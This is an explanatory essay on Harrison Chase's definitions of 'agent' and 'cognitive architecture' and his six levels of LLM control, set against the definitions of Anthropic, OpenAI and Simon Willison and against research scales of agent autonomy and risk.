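# Harrison Chase's definitions of "agent" and "cognitive architecture"

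## Where the two terms came from, 2022 to 2023

An AI agent is a program in which the output of a large language model (LLM), a model trained on text to produce text, affects what the program does next. People disagree about how much influence the model must have for the program to count as an agent. Harrison Chase gave his answer in two short posts in the summer of 2024. In June, LangChain's *What is an agent?* defined an agent as a system that uses an LLM to decide the control flow of an application, meaning the order in which its steps run. In July, in *What is a "cognitive architecture"?*, Chase (2024) sorted LLM applications into six designs and used "cognitive architecture" as the general term for such a design.

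Chase is co-founder and chief executive of LangChain, a San Francisco company whose free software helps programmers build agents. The company earns its money from LangSmith, a set of paid tools for building, testing and monitoring agents. It was valued at $3 billion in November 2026 (Deutscher, 2026, *AI agent tooling provider LangChain secures $300M investment*). The company has kept Chase's definition, which Ou (2026) repeats almost word for word in *What is an AI agent?*.

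### Prompts, tools and control flow

Suppose a shop wants a program that answers customers' emails, and a customer asks whether she can still return a pair of shoes. The program sends the LLM a prompt, which is text containing the shop's instructions and the customer's question, and the LLM produces a reply. A single exchange like this is an LLM call.

The reply may well be wrong, because the model has never seen the shop's returns policy. One remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the program searches the shop's documents, copies the relevant passages into the prompt, and then calls the model, which answers from those passages. Chase (2023), in *Building Context-Aware Reasoning Applications with LangChain and LangSmith*, compared this to an open-book test. But if the policy allows returns within 30 days, the model also needs the date the shoes arrived. For that it needs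 a tool, a function that the program can run when the model's output calls for it. This tool would look up an order by its number.

In the RAG version, a programmer has fixed the control flow, so every email leads to a search and then an answer. The program could instead let the model choose the steps. The model might look up the customer's order, search the policy, search again because the first result covered only clothing, and then reply. For a thank-you note, it might skip the search. Chase drew much the same contrast in a 2024 interview, Sequoia Capital's *LangChain’s Harrison Chase on Building the Orchestration Layer for AI Agents*, when the hosts asked him what an agent is.

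### The tool-calling loop

The usual way to leave those choices to a model is a loop. Chase (2023), in *OpenAI's Bet on a Cognitive Architecture*, described it that November roughly as follows:

1. The program calls the LLM with the user's request.
2. The LLM produces either a response to the user or one or more actions to take. If it produces a response, the program passes it on and the loop ends.
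3. If it produces an action, the program carries the action out and collects the result, which Chase called the observation.
4. The program adds the action and the observation to the prompt, in a running record called the "agent scratchpad", and calls the LLM again.

In the shoes example, the first call might produce a request to look up the order, and the observation would be a delivery date twelve days ago. The second call might produce a search of the returns policy, and the third an answer. The model keeps nothing between calls, so the scratchpad is its only record of the earlier steps, and the prompt gets long when the task is long. The loop also needs a way to stop. In *Agents*, a lecture from May 2023, Chase (2023) gave two options. The model can signal that it has finished, or the programmer can write a rule that ends the loop.

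### From MRKL to AutoGPT

Chase traced this design back to 2022. *MRKL Systems* (Karpas, Abend and colleagues, May 2022) described a system from AI21 Labs in which a router, a specialized neural network, sends each input to the most suitable module, such as a calculator, a currency converter or a company database, with a general-purpose LLM as the fallback. The test case was arithmetic. GPT-3, without a calculator, got 80% of three-digit additions right and 9% of five-digit ones. Karpas and colleagues trained their own model, on one-digit problems only, to pick out the numbers and the operation and pass them to a calculator. The system then added numbers of up to nine digits without error. It could also pass one module's output to another, but the design is closer to a router than to a loop.

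The loop itself appeared in October 2022, when *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) combined reasoning and acting in a single prompt. The prompt contained a few worked examples, each a sequence of thoughts, actions and observations, and the model continued the pattern for a new question. For factual questions, the model's three actions were to search for a Wikipedia page and get its first five sentences, to look up a string within the page, and to finish with an answer.

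In the paper's notation, an agent at step *t* has a context *c*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ) of all observations and actions so far, and it picks its next action from a set *A*. ReAct enlarges that set to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the space of language. An action from *L*, called a thought, doesn't affect the outside world or produce an observation. It is only added to the context, where later steps can use it. Chase calls this context the scratchpad.

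ReAct's gains were uneven. With Google's PaLM model, it got 27.4% right on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require two or more Wikipedia passages. Acting without thoughts got 25.7%, and reasoning without tools got 29.4%. On FEVER, a fact-checking test, ReAct got 60.9% and reasoning alone got 56.3%. In a sample of HotpotQA runs that Yao and colleagues read, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures when the model reasoned alone and for none of ReAct's. But 47% of ReAct's failures were reasoning errors, and a frequent one was that the model kept repeating its previous thoughts and actions.

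Chase says LangChain added ReAct to its software around the end of 2022. The same loop became famous a few months later. According to Latent Space's *The Anatomy of Autonomy*, independent developers released AutoGPT on March 30, 2023 and a similar project, BabyAGI, on April 2, and AutoGPT soon topped the trending lists on Twitter and GitHub. AutoGPT gave the loop more tools and much larger goals, such as building up a Twitter following. A scratchpad holding every step of such a task would have become too long for the prompt, so AutoGPT stored its steps in a searchable database and retrieved the relevant ones, as LangChain explained in a blog post that April. BabyAGI drew up a list of tasks, carried out the first, and revised the list based on the result. LangChain's engineers thought this might help because they had noticed, anecdotally, that ordinary agents sometimes lost track of the objective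 after a few steps.

The excitement faded by late summer. Chase later said in the Sequoia Capital interview that AutoGPT's design was "very general and very unconstrained". That captured people's imaginations, but businesses wanted to automate specific jobs with set rules and procedures, which a general loop lacked. This explanation is plausible, though Chase offered no measurements, and LangChain was by then putting most of its effort into software for the more constrained designs he recommended. The failures that Yao and colleagues recorded suggest a second cause. A model that gets stuck repeating itself on a Wikipedia question will not manage an open-ended project, however well someone specifies the rules. Chase allowed for this too, saying that better planning and longer context windows would help general agents. Better models can fix this second problem without any change to the loop,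 and simple loops did succeed later.

### Chase's account of agents in 2023

In the May 2023 lecture, Chase described agents as systems that use a language model as a "reasoning engine" to work out, from the user's request, what to do in the world outside the model. Much of the lecture covered problems with agents. They call the wrong tool, or call one when they need none. They output raw text that other software may fail to parse. They drift from the objective, and they are hard to evaluate because an agent can reach the right answer by a wasteful route. The phrase "reasoning engine" makes the definition depend on whether the model reasons, which is hard to establish. The 2024 definition is easier to apply because anyone who can read the program can see whether the code or the model picks the next step.

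That October, Chase (2023) told a TED AI audience in *The magical AI assistants of the future* that models like ChatGPT are only one piece of a useful assistant. His slide on levels of autonomy came from this talk, and he returned to it in both 2024 posts. He gave a fuller version at the AI Engineer Summit the same year. There he went from plain code to AutoGPT, asking at each level whether the model determines only the output, also which step comes next, or even which steps exist. Many of the looping systems he saw had separate stages for planning, executing and checking. At the top level, he said, the code no longer separates these stages, and the model has to determine when to plan and when to check. He also mentioned Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft and writes new tools for itself as it plays. He warned that the scheme might be out of date in three months.

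The November post was a response to OpenAI, which had just released two products built on the tool-calling loop: the Assistants API, for programmers, and GPTs, customized versions of ChatGPT that people can make largely without code. Chase set them against a list of five levels:

1. A single LLM call, which determines only the application's output.
2. A chain of LLM calls, which still determines only the output.
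3. A router, in which the LLM chooses the tool, prompt or source of documents to use.
4. A state machine, in which the LLM chooses the next step within a loop, but the code lists the permitted transitions.
5. An agent, in which the LLM alone determines the transitions.

He put OpenAI's products at level five, even though a person chooses the tools a GPT can use. (The 2024 version adds plain code at the bottom, which makes six levels, and describes the top level more strictly.)

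Chase wrote that many of the "autonomous agents" he found useful were really complex chains or something closer to state machines, and gave two public examples. GPT-Researcher, which writes research reports, is a complex chain. It breaks a question into sub-questions, finds links for each, summarizes every link and combines the summaries into a report, always in that order. Sweep, which fixes problems in software, is a state machine. It searches the code, makes a plan, carries it out and validates the result. It makes a new plan if the result fails and opens a pull request (a proposed change for a person to review) if it passes. Lu (2023), in *Sweep's Core Algorithm*, wrote that Sweep validates its changes by reading them for logical errors and running the project's automated checks on GitHub.

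Even the systems that used the loop tended to limit what the model had to work out. Chase distinguished pulling context from pushing it. An agent that answers questions from a database can pull the list of tables by calling a tool, or the program can push the list into the prompt before the model starts. In the more reliable agents he saw, programmers pushed a good deal of the context.

Chase judged that the agent design was, "by all accounts", "not reliable enough for serious applications", and that OpenAI was betting the design's problems would go away over time. He gave no failure rates. He based his judgment on what he saw among teams building such systems. This gave him a wide view of the field, but the teams included LangChain's customers, and LangChain had just released OpenGPTs, an open alternative to the products he was criticizing. Two named examples show that constrained designs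 could work in 2023, but not how often the agent loop failed on the same jobs.

### "Cognitive architecture" before Chase

Chase credited the phrase "cognitive architecture" to Flo Crivello, founder of the AI assistant company Lindy. Crivello was using it by September 2023, when Tizkova (2023) quoted him in *Building tools for LLM agents with Flo Crivello* as saying that finding the right cognitive architecture was "insanely challenging". He used the phrase for everything Lindy built around a model it had not made itself. Cerebral Valley's *CV Deep Dive* describes the same idea as "the layers on top" of the LLM.

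The phrase is decades older than that. In cognitive science, a cognitive architecture is a theory of the fixed structures of the human mind and a computer program that implements it. The two best-known examples come from Carnegie Mellon University. John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom created Soar in 1983 as a set of building blocks for generally intelligent agents. ACT-R, mainly the work of John Anderson and Christian Lebiere, is meant to identify the basic operations of the mind, so that a researcher can model any human task as a series of them.

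*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) explains how Soar works. Soar stores its knowledge of what to do as production rules, each pairing a condition with an action. A thermostat rule, for example, might turn the furnace off if it is on and the temperature is above 72 degrees. Working memory holds current perceptions and goals, while long-term memory holds the rules, facts about the world and a record of past experience. In each cycle, Soar compares its rules with working memory, proposes and ranks possible actions, and carries out the best one. If no action is valid, or several tie, it sets a subgoal to resolve the impasse. It can also learn by writing new rules. Such systems lost favor in AI because they needed many hand-written rules and worked only where logical statements could describe the situation.

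LLMs seemed to remove both obstacles, and Sumers and colleagues proposed a framework, CoALA, that replaces most of the hand-written rules with an LLM. They treat the model as a kind of production system that, given a text *X*, appends a continuation *Y* with probability *P*(*Y*|*X*). They keep three things from the older tradition. The first is memory, divided as in Soar into working memory and long-term stores of experiences, facts and procedures. The second is the action space, which includes internal actions such as retrieving a memory, reasoning or learning, and external ones such as moving a robot or visiting a website. The third is a decision procedure that proposes, evaluates and selects actions in a repeating cycle. ReAct is a very simple case, with no long-term memory beyond the model and its code and no step for comparing options. Voyager has a growing library of skills, which counts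 as procedural memory that the agent can write to.

Chase knew this work because he had proofread the paper and given feedback on it, according to its acknowledgements. But in his July 2024 post, he attributed the phrase to Crivello. After several readers pointed out the phrase's history, he added an undated note at the top of the post, conceding that the older definition and the research behind it were more comprehensive than his own. He asked people to read the post as mapping his experience with LLM applications onto that field.

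The largest omission from Chase's 2024 definition is memory. The definition covers the flow of code, prompts and LLM calls from a user's input to an action or response, so it has no separate place for what a system retains from one task to the next. Two assistants could follow the same flow even if only one of them remembered past customers. Under CoALA, they would be different designs. Chase had used the term somewhat more broadly in November 2023, when he counted the way an application supplies context to the model as part of its cognitive architecture. He also gives little attention to learning, except at the top level, where a system may rewrite its own prompts, tools or code.

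He also dropped the idea of a fixed structure. Soar's architecture stays the same from task to task while its knowledge changes, whereas Chase expected developers to try new cognitive architectures about as often as new prompts. Someone deciding how to build an email assistant loses little by this, because the choice between a chain and a loop does not depend on any theory of the mind. Chase himself, in the Sequoia Capital interview, called the term "just a fancy way of saying" how information flows from the user's input to the output.

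## The definition and the six levels in the two 2024 posts

By June 2024, people were asking Chase almost daily what an agent was. He answered on LangChain's blog with his control-flow definition, but he also raised an objection to it. Suppose an LLM reads each incoming message and routes it to either a sales path or a complaints path. The program is an agent under the definition because the LLM decides the control flow. But people often think of agents as advanced, autonomous and human-like, and few would use the word for a program that only chooses between two paths.

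### From "agent" to "agentic"

Chase got around the problem with an idea from Andrew Ng, the machine-learning researcher who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI. Ng had taken part in conversations about whether particular systems should count as agents, and he thought people shouldn't look for a yes-or-no answer. In a letter to his readers, *Welcoming Diverse Approaches Keeps Machine Learning Strong*, he proposed the adjective "agentic", which allows for degrees. Ng saw a gray zone between programs that prompt a model once, which are clearly not agents, and programs that take a high-level instruction, make a plan, use tools and work through many steps, which clearly are. He wanted to include everyone working in that zone.

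Ng argued from the history of machine learning. About 20 years earlier, he wrote, statistics departments at a number of universities had decided that it wasn't really statistics, which was one reason it grew mostly in computer science departments. He also liked "agentic" because mainly technical people used it, so an article containing the word was less likely to be marketing, at least for the time being.

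Chase took up the idea and compared it to the levels of autonomy for self-driving cars. In his version, a system counts as more agentic when its LLM has a larger say in what it does. He still held this view the following April, when he wrote in *How to think about agent frameworks* (Chase, 2025) that he hated talking about whether something is an agent and preferred to talk about how agentic it is.

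Ng's scale starts lower than Chase's. Ng's list of agentic design patterns includes reflection, in which a model criticizes and revises its own work. A program that always asks for a draft, then a critique, then a revision uses this pattern, but the code fixes the order, so the model doesn't decide any of the control flow. By Chase's measure, the program would not be agentic at all. That suits his purpose of helping people design and describe software, while Ng mainly wanted to stop arguments about who belonged in the field.

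### What a cognitive architecture is

In the July post, Chase summed up a cognitive architecture as "how your system thinks". He liked the word "cognitive" because agentic systems rely on an LLM to reason about what to do, and "architecture" because building them still involves a good deal of ordinary software engineering.

Chase explained "cognitive" a little differently in the Sequoia Capital interview. He said that a person who knows how to do a task has a mental model of it, which a developer can encode in software. This explanation fits the more constrained designs better, such as a fixed chain, where the developer has done most of the planning. Chase said that custom architectures shift responsibility for planning from the LLM to a human.

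### The six levels

The July post sorts these architectures into the levels on Chase's TED AI slide. The levels differ in which of three decisions, phrased by Ou as questions, the code makes and which the LLM makes.

| Level | What a step produces | Which step runs next | Which steps exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Code | Code | Code |
| Single LLM call | LLM | Code | Code |
| Chain | LLM | Code | Code |
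| Router | LLM | LLM, without looping back | Code |
| State machine | LLM | LLM, repeatedly | Code |
| Autonomous agent | LLM | LLM, repeatedly | LLM |

The three answers are the same for a single call and a chain, which differ only in the number of calls. A state machine differs from a router only in having a loop.

A fictional refund request shows what changes from one level to the next. A customer of the shoe shop writes that her new shoes don't fit and asks for her money back.

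With plain code, the program can't read an email, so she has to fill in a form with her order number. The program checks whether the shoes arrived within the last 30 days and either pays the refund or refuses it. Chase hardly considered this a cognitive architecture.

With a single LLM call, the program puts her email, her order record and the returns policy into a prompt, and the model now writes the output, a draft reply for an employee to send. The model can handle a rambling or badly spelled email, but its draft can also include a refund that the policy forbids.

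In a chain, one call extracts the order number and the reason from the email, the code looks up the order, and another call writes the reply. The first call's output affects what information the second call gets, but every email goes through the same steps, even a thank-you note with no order number.

With a router, the developer no longer knows in advance which steps will run. The model reads the email and picks a branch: refund, exchange, or transfer to an employee. That branch then runs to its end, so if the model mistakes a complaint about late delivery for a refund request, it can't switch to another branch.

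A state machine provides that chance by putting the choice inside a loop. The model can look up the order, search the policy, ask the customer for a photo of the shoes, check the order again, and decide when it has finished. The code still sets limits. It might allow a refund only after a successful order lookup, and never for more than the customer paid.

At the top level, the system can change its own tools and instructions. If the customer paid partly with a gift card and the shop has no tool for splitting a refund, the system could write and test one, then save it for similar refunds. It might also rewrite its own instructions about late returns. Chase described this level as the removal of guardrails, though a shop would have good reason to keep them on anything that pays out money.

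### Voyager and a refund bot

Chase's example of the top level was Voyager, the Minecraft agent. In *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 proposed a task that suited the agent's situation, such as crafting a stone shovel, and wrote a program to carry it out. The next prompt included feedback from the game and any error messages, and GPT-4 revised the program. A separate GPT-4 call judged whether the task was complete. If it was, the system added the program to a skill library, leaving GPT-4 itself unchanged. For each new task, the system retrieved the five most relevant skills, which GPT-4 could use in new programs.

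Voyager discovered 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the other agents in the comparison. To test the skill library, Wang and colleagues also set four unfamiliar tasks in a new Minecraft world, with three attempts at each. Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts with its library. Without it, Voyager succeeded in 11 but needed more rounds, for example about 30 instead of 18 to make a golden sword. AutoGPT failed all 12 attempts on its own and succeeded in four with Voyager's library. There were few attempts, but the results suggest that the saved skills were useful in themselves, since they helped even an agent that had not written them.

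Most business software is far from this level. One program can mix several levels. In LangChain's tutorial on building a support bot for an online music store, an LLM first classifies each message as a refund request or a question about music, which makes this part a router. Music questions go to a tool-calling loop that can look up tracks, albums and artists.

For a refund request, an LLM fills in a form with whatever invoice number, name and phone number the customer has given. Ordinary code then reads the form. If it finds an invoice number, it pays the refund. If it finds a full name and phone number, it looks up the customer's purchases. Otherwise the bot asks for the missing details. It's debatable whether the LLM decides the control flow, because its output determines which path runs but the developer wrote the rule for choosing. The advantage is that the developer can test the rule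 without calling a model.

### How the possible paths multiply

A router with three branches has three possible paths, and a developer can test them all. Now suppose a loop offers three actions or "finish" at each turn, and the program stops it after ten actions. There are 3ᵏ different sequences of *k* actions, so the number of possible paths is

1 + 3 + 3² + … + 3¹⁰ = (3¹¹ − 1) / 2 = 88,573.

Without the cap there is no limit. Chase pointed out that a state machine could in theory make an unlimited number of LLM calls. The figure is only illustrative. A working system would probably use a few of these paths most of the time, but the developer can't be sure in advance which ones.

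Errors can also build up. If each step is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, then *n* steps are all right with probability *p*ⁿ. At 95% per step, a router's single choice is wrong about one time in 20, while ten steps in a row all succeed about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.599). This too is an illustration, which assumes that the steps are equally hard and that the system never notices and repairs a mistake.

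Measured results fall both above and below the formula's predictions. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on jobs that required operating other software, both as single subtasks and in chains of up to 20. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the single subtasks, from which the formula predicts a pass rate of about 35% on chains of 20, but the actual rate was 72.7%. Part of the gap comes from the grading, because a chain could pass without meeting every check on its intermediate steps. Wan and colleagues also think that a model that handles the early parts of a run is more likely to handle the later ones.

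On the other hand, *p* may fall during a run. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), mean accuracy per step was 0.58 in the first third of long runs and 0.44 in the last third, so a forecast based on the early steps would be too optimistic. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) concludes that treating errors as independent is a useful baseline but not a confirmed law. The 60% figure therefore shows why long runs are a concern, but it can't be used to predict how often a particular agent will fail.

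### What more agentic systems need

Chase thought the spectrum was useful because a system's place on it could guide how developers build and run it. The more agentic a system is, he wrote, the more they need five things:

- **Orchestration:** a framework for arranging the steps, with support for branches and loops.
- **Durable running:** a way to run long tasks in the background and recover from errors halfway through.
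- **Control during a run:** ways to watch what the system is doing and change its state or instructions if it goes off course.
- **Repeated evaluation:** several runs of each test, because randomness compounds, and checks on the intermediate steps as well as the final output.
- **Step-level monitoring:** a record of every step, which developers can search for runs that contain a particular step.

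LangChain offers products for all five. Chase ended the June post by naming LangGraph as the company's software for building, running and interacting with agents, and LangSmith as its product for testing and monitoring them. The company therefore gains if developers accept that agents need new tools. Chase later weakened the connection between these needs and the spectrum, writing in the April 2025 post that features such as fault tolerance, human oversight and debugging help with fixed workflows as well as agents. For example, a chain that takes two hours needs durable running as much as a loop that takes that long.

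Research from outside LangChain also supports the argument for watching individual steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the error and the visible failure was 67% of the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction. A developer who checked only the final answer would learn that the run had failed, but not where it went wrong. An LLM annotated the runs. The sample contains no successful runs, so it can't show how many early errors turn out to be harmless.

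Testing the steps is hard. LangChain's refund tutorial scores a run by the share of expected steps it completes in the right order. If a customer gives her name and phone number and asks for a refund, the bot should enter the refund section and look up her purchases. The score ignores extra steps, so a bot that then refunded all of her purchases without asking would still get full marks. Chase wanted such tests to show how efficiently an agent works, and this score can't measure that either.

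### Where the scheme is inconsistent

The two posts use the word "agent" differently. Under the June definition, a router is an agent. In July, Chase reserved the word for the top level, though he corrected himself to "autonomous agent" in the same sentence. The correction makes the two posts easier to reconcile, because an autonomous agent can be the most agentic kind of agent. In later documentation, LangChain follows the June usage and calls a router "an agent architecture".

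The tool-calling loop is harder to place, and it matters more because people often call this design an agent. In the case considered here, the LLM can use only tools that the developer supplies. In November 2023, Chase put products of this kind at the agent level. In June 2024, he wrote that a system that runs in a loop until the LLM decides to finish would be a state machine. The loop also seems to be a state machine under the July criteria, since it can't add tools or change its own instructions. But in the Sequoia Capital interview, also from 2024, he described LangChain's original agent class as "basically this autonomous agent thing". That class was a loop that took a model, a prompt and a set of tools from the developer.

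The confusion seems to come from the last column of the table. In his 2023 talk at the AI Engineer Summit, Chase spoke of who determines which *sequences* of steps are available, but in the July 2024 post he wrote about who decides which *steps* are available. In a tool-calling loop, the developer fixes the list of tools, but the LLM can use them in any order. The loop therefore belongs at the top level if the column is about sequences, and one level down if it is about steps.

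The top level also combines two changes that can occur separately. In the 2023 talk, Chase associated it both with systems that create new tools and with systems whose code no longer separates planning, acting and checking. Voyager creates tools, but Wang and colleagues fixed the stages of its outer loop. Voyager proposes a task, writes a program, checks the result and saves the skill, and after four failed rounds it moves on to another task. AutoGPT had fewer fixed stages but no skill library. A program could even meet part of the July description without a loop. If the first call in a chain writes the prompt for the second, the system changes its own instructions even though the order of the steps stays the same.

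On the spectrum, a two-way router is slightly agentic, so nobody needs to decide whether it is an agent. The spectrum doesn't settle how to rank Voyager against AutoGPT, because each gives the model a kind of freedom that the other lacks. In *LangGraph for Agentic Applications*, LangChain also measures the spectrum by how often an LLM makes decisions about control flow, and it counts a system as more agentic if the LLM makes them in a loop. By that measure, a loop that looked up forty orders would rank above a short run in which the system wrote itself a new tool. The same program would also be more agentic when it handled a difficult email than when it handled an easy one.

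Other researchers have dealt with this by using more than one scale. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) reports that recent frameworks have converged on a spectrum with several dimensions. Chase's three questions can work this way too, if developers report the answers separately instead of combining them into a single level. For example, developers can describe the tool-calling loop clearly, whether or not anyone calls it an autonomous agent, by saying that the LLM decides the outputs and the order of the steps and the developer decides which tools exist.

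## Competing definitions of an agent, December 2024 to 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and the programmer Simon Willison each published a definition of an agent in the year and a half after Chase's posts. All three count the tool-calling loop as an agent, the design that is hardest to place in Chase's levels. They differ from Chase over simpler programs such as routers, and none has a separate category for systems that write their own tools. Researchers concerned with risk also built scales, some of which leave out control flow.

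### Workflows and agents

In December 2024, Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, divided what it called agentic systems into workflows and agents. A workflow runs LLMs and tools "through predefined code paths", while in an agent, LLMs "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". Schluntz and Zhang added that an agent is typically just an LLM using tools in a loop and checking its progress against feedback from its environment, such as the result of a tool call.

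"Building Effective Agents" lists five workflow patterns. Two are Chase's chain and router. In a third, several LLM calls run in parallel and code combines the results. In the orchestrator-workers pattern, one LLM splits a task into subtasks and assigns them to other LLMs. In the evaluator-optimizer pattern, one LLM writes a draft and another criticizes it, in a loop.

The orchestrator decides during the run which subtasks to create, and in a complex search the evaluator decides whether to search again. By Chase's measure, both LLMs therefore decide part of the control flow, and the evaluator's loop makes its system a state machine. Anthropic still classes both patterns as workflows, presumably because a developer has fixed each LLM's role and the order in which they act.

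### Independent work and tools in a loop

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, published in April 2025 for product and engineering teams, defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". It excludes applications that don't use an LLM to control how the work proceeds, such as simple chatbots. Without that exclusion, the definition would also cover a bank's standing order to pay rent. The guide adds that an agent recognizes when the work is complete, can correct its own actions, chooses its tools within set guardrails, and can hand control back to the user if it fails.

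OpenAI uses "workflow" to mean the steps needed to reach a user's goal, whoever chooses them, so an agent carries out a workflow. Anthropic instead uses the word for the alternative to an agent.

Willison had avoided the word "agent" for years because everyone seemed to mean something different by it. He once asked for definitions on Twitter, received 211, and had Google's Gemini model sort them into 13 groups. By September 2025 he thought that people who build LLM software had more or less agreed on a definition. *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (Willison, 2025) gives it as "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." The goal gives the loop a stopping point. Willison didn't specify who sets the goal, because one LLM can set a goal for another.

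The lack of a shared definition caused much of an apparent disagreement the following month between Willison and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Willison accepted 2025 as the year of agents, and the next day Karpathy said in an interview that agents would take about a decade. Karpathy had in mind something like an employee or intern, who remembers what you tell them and keeps learning. Willison, who recorded the exchange in his running collection, *19 posts tagged “agent-definitions”*, agreed that nobody would have that in 2025, but pointed out that coding agents that ran tools in a loop had already arrived.

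### Three systems under four definitions

Three versions of the shoe shop's refund system can serve as a test: the router, a tool-calling loop with fixed tools, and a self-modifying agent, which is the same loop but can also write and save new tools.

| Definition | Router | Loop with fixed tools | Self-modifying agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chase | Agent, slightly agentic | Agent, more agentic | Agent, most agentic |
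| Anthropic | Workflow | Agent | Agent |
| OpenAI | Probably not an agent | Agent, if it works independently | Agent, if it stays within guardrails |
| Willison | Not an agent | Agent | Agent |

The definitions differ most clearly on routers. A router has no loop, so it isn't an agent by Willison's definition, and Anthropic lists routing as a workflow. OpenAI's definition is harder to apply. A router does control which steps run, but it can't correct a wrong choice or tell whether the work is complete. However, OpenAI's guide includes sample code for a "triage agent" whose only job is to pass each customer to the right specialist agent.

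Only Chase's scale separates a system that runs in a loop from one that also modifies itself. The other definitions don't cover who made the tools, so they are little help to a developer deciding whether to let the model write its own. OpenAI's condition about guardrails comes closest, since Chase described his top level as removing guardrails, but he meant limits on which steps the system can take, while OpenAI mostly means checks on inputs, outputs and tool use. For example, a shop could let its system write new tools and still have OpenAI's kind of guardrail by screening every payment.

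The results change if an employee has to approve every action the loop takes. The system is still an agent for Chase, Anthropic and Willison, because the LLM chooses the steps. It is much harder to say that the system accomplishes tasks independently, as OpenAI requires, so OpenAI's definition reflects a difference that the others miss.

### Chase's reply to OpenAI

Chase responded to OpenAI's guide on April 20, 2025, angered by a passage criticizing frameworks that make developers lay out every branch and loop in advance as a graph. LangChain's LangGraph is roughly this kind of framework, and OpenAI was recommending its own Agents SDK instead, so the two companies were competing for the same developers.

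Chase wrote that OpenAI's definition was vague and "not practical at all", and that it didn't help him understand what an agent is. He preferred Anthropic's because it was more precise and technical, and treated workflows and agents as two types of agentic system.

Chase's complaint fits OpenAI's sentence better than it fits the rest of the guide. The guide excludes applications whose LLM doesn't control the work, a rule close to his own definition. He also acknowledged that the two companies had basically the same design in mind, the tool-calling loop.

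Chase still preferred Ng's question of how agentic a system is, because nearly all the agentic systems LangChain saw in production combined workflows and agents. In LangChain's music store bot, for example, a router leads either to a fixed form-filling step or to a tool-calling loop. Calling the whole bot an agent or a workflow would obscure this combination, but so would giving it a single position on a spectrum. Anthropic's terms work well enough if developers apply them to the parts and describe the bot as a workflow that contains an agent.

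### The case for defining agents by results

OpenAI's approach suits people who never see the code. *A business leader’s guide to working with agents*, which is mainly about ready-made agents, defines an agent as a system that can plan, decide and act independently to achieve a goal, within guardrails that people set. A shop owner who buys a refund bot probably can't find out whether it contains a router or a loop, but she can count how many requests it settles without an employee.

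Even the company that supplies the model may not know how an agent is designed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied how customers used Claude, but the researchers could see little of the software that customers had built around it. So they set aside the 2024 distinction and counted as an agent any AI system with tools that let it take actions. Their choice shows how hard it is to apply a test based on control flow from outside, though their definition isn't based on results.

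A definition by results can also allow for degrees. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper, describes agentic systems as ones that adaptably pursue complex goals with limited direct supervision. In a talk about the paper, OpenAI called the degree to which a system can do this its "agenticness". Supervision and complex goals are closer to a regulator's concerns than the number of branches in a program.

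The drawback of this definition is that whether a system counts as an agent depends on how good its model is. If a developer replaces a weak model with a strong one, a loop that used to need constant help may start to work independently, and so become an agent without any change to its code. The shop owner would find that useful to know, but it makes "agent" a poor label for a software design.

### Scales for judging risk

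Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, stayed close to Chase's approach. The researchers, all at the AI company Hugging Face, ranked systems by the model's effect on the program's flow:

1. A simple processor has no effect on the flow.
2. A router chooses between paths.
3. A tool call lets the model choose a function and the inputs to it.
4. A multi-step agent controls what happens next and whether the program continues.
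5. A fully autonomous agent writes and runs new code.

They collected statements about agents from industry surveys, case studies and news articles, grouped them under 14 values such as accuracy and privacy, and considered how each value would fare at higher levels. They concluded that risks to people grow as users give up control, and that nobody should build the fifth level. Their security point is the best argument for linking control flow to risk. At the first four levels, developers control the code the system can access, so they can, for instance, block it from contacting third parties. A system that writes its own code could open a breach that no developer foresaw. Their case is reasoned, but they did not measure how often systems at each level cause harm.

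The top of this scale doesn't quite match the top of Chase's. If one of the fixed tools in a loop runs any code the model writes, Chase could still call the system a state machine, because the developer supplied the tool. Mitchell and colleagues' list of levels would put the same system at the top, although elsewhere they reserve "fully autonomous" for systems that can write and run code "beyond predefined constraints". A coding agent that works only inside a restricted folder is therefore hard to place.

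Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, ranked agents by what is left for the user to do. In the shoe shop, the user would be an employee. At the first level she is an operator, who handles the refund herself and calls on the agent for help. At the second she is a collaborator, who shares the planning and the work. At the third she is a consultant, who gives advice while the agent leads. At the fourth she is an approver, who hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs permission for something important. At the fifth she is an observer, who can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

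Feng and colleagues described one research agent at all five levels, keeping the model, tools, computer and request the same. They argued that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its abilities. An agent whose only tool is a calculator might run unattended all day, while one with many powerful tools might stop often to ask for advice. Autonomy is also separate from control flow. A self-modifying agent could ask for approval of every tool it writes, and a router could pay refunds unsupervised.

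So the program's code may not reveal an agent's level. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) proposed scoring the code for impact and oversight without running the agent, which is cheaper and safer than a live test. Feng and colleagues accepted this as a first check, but thought it missed how the user and the agent interact. They suggested running the agent alone, then gradually adding help until it reaches a set success rate. The least help it needs determines its level. They wanted to keep autonomy separate from ability, but this test measures both. A weak model would need more help, and so get a lower level, even in a system designed to run unattended.

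In July 2026, *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopted the user-role scale as a measure of autonomy, with stricter governance for higher levels. The names of the levels can mislead. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium from that September, includes both this scale, on which the user is a consultant at level three, and another on which the AI is the consultant at level two.

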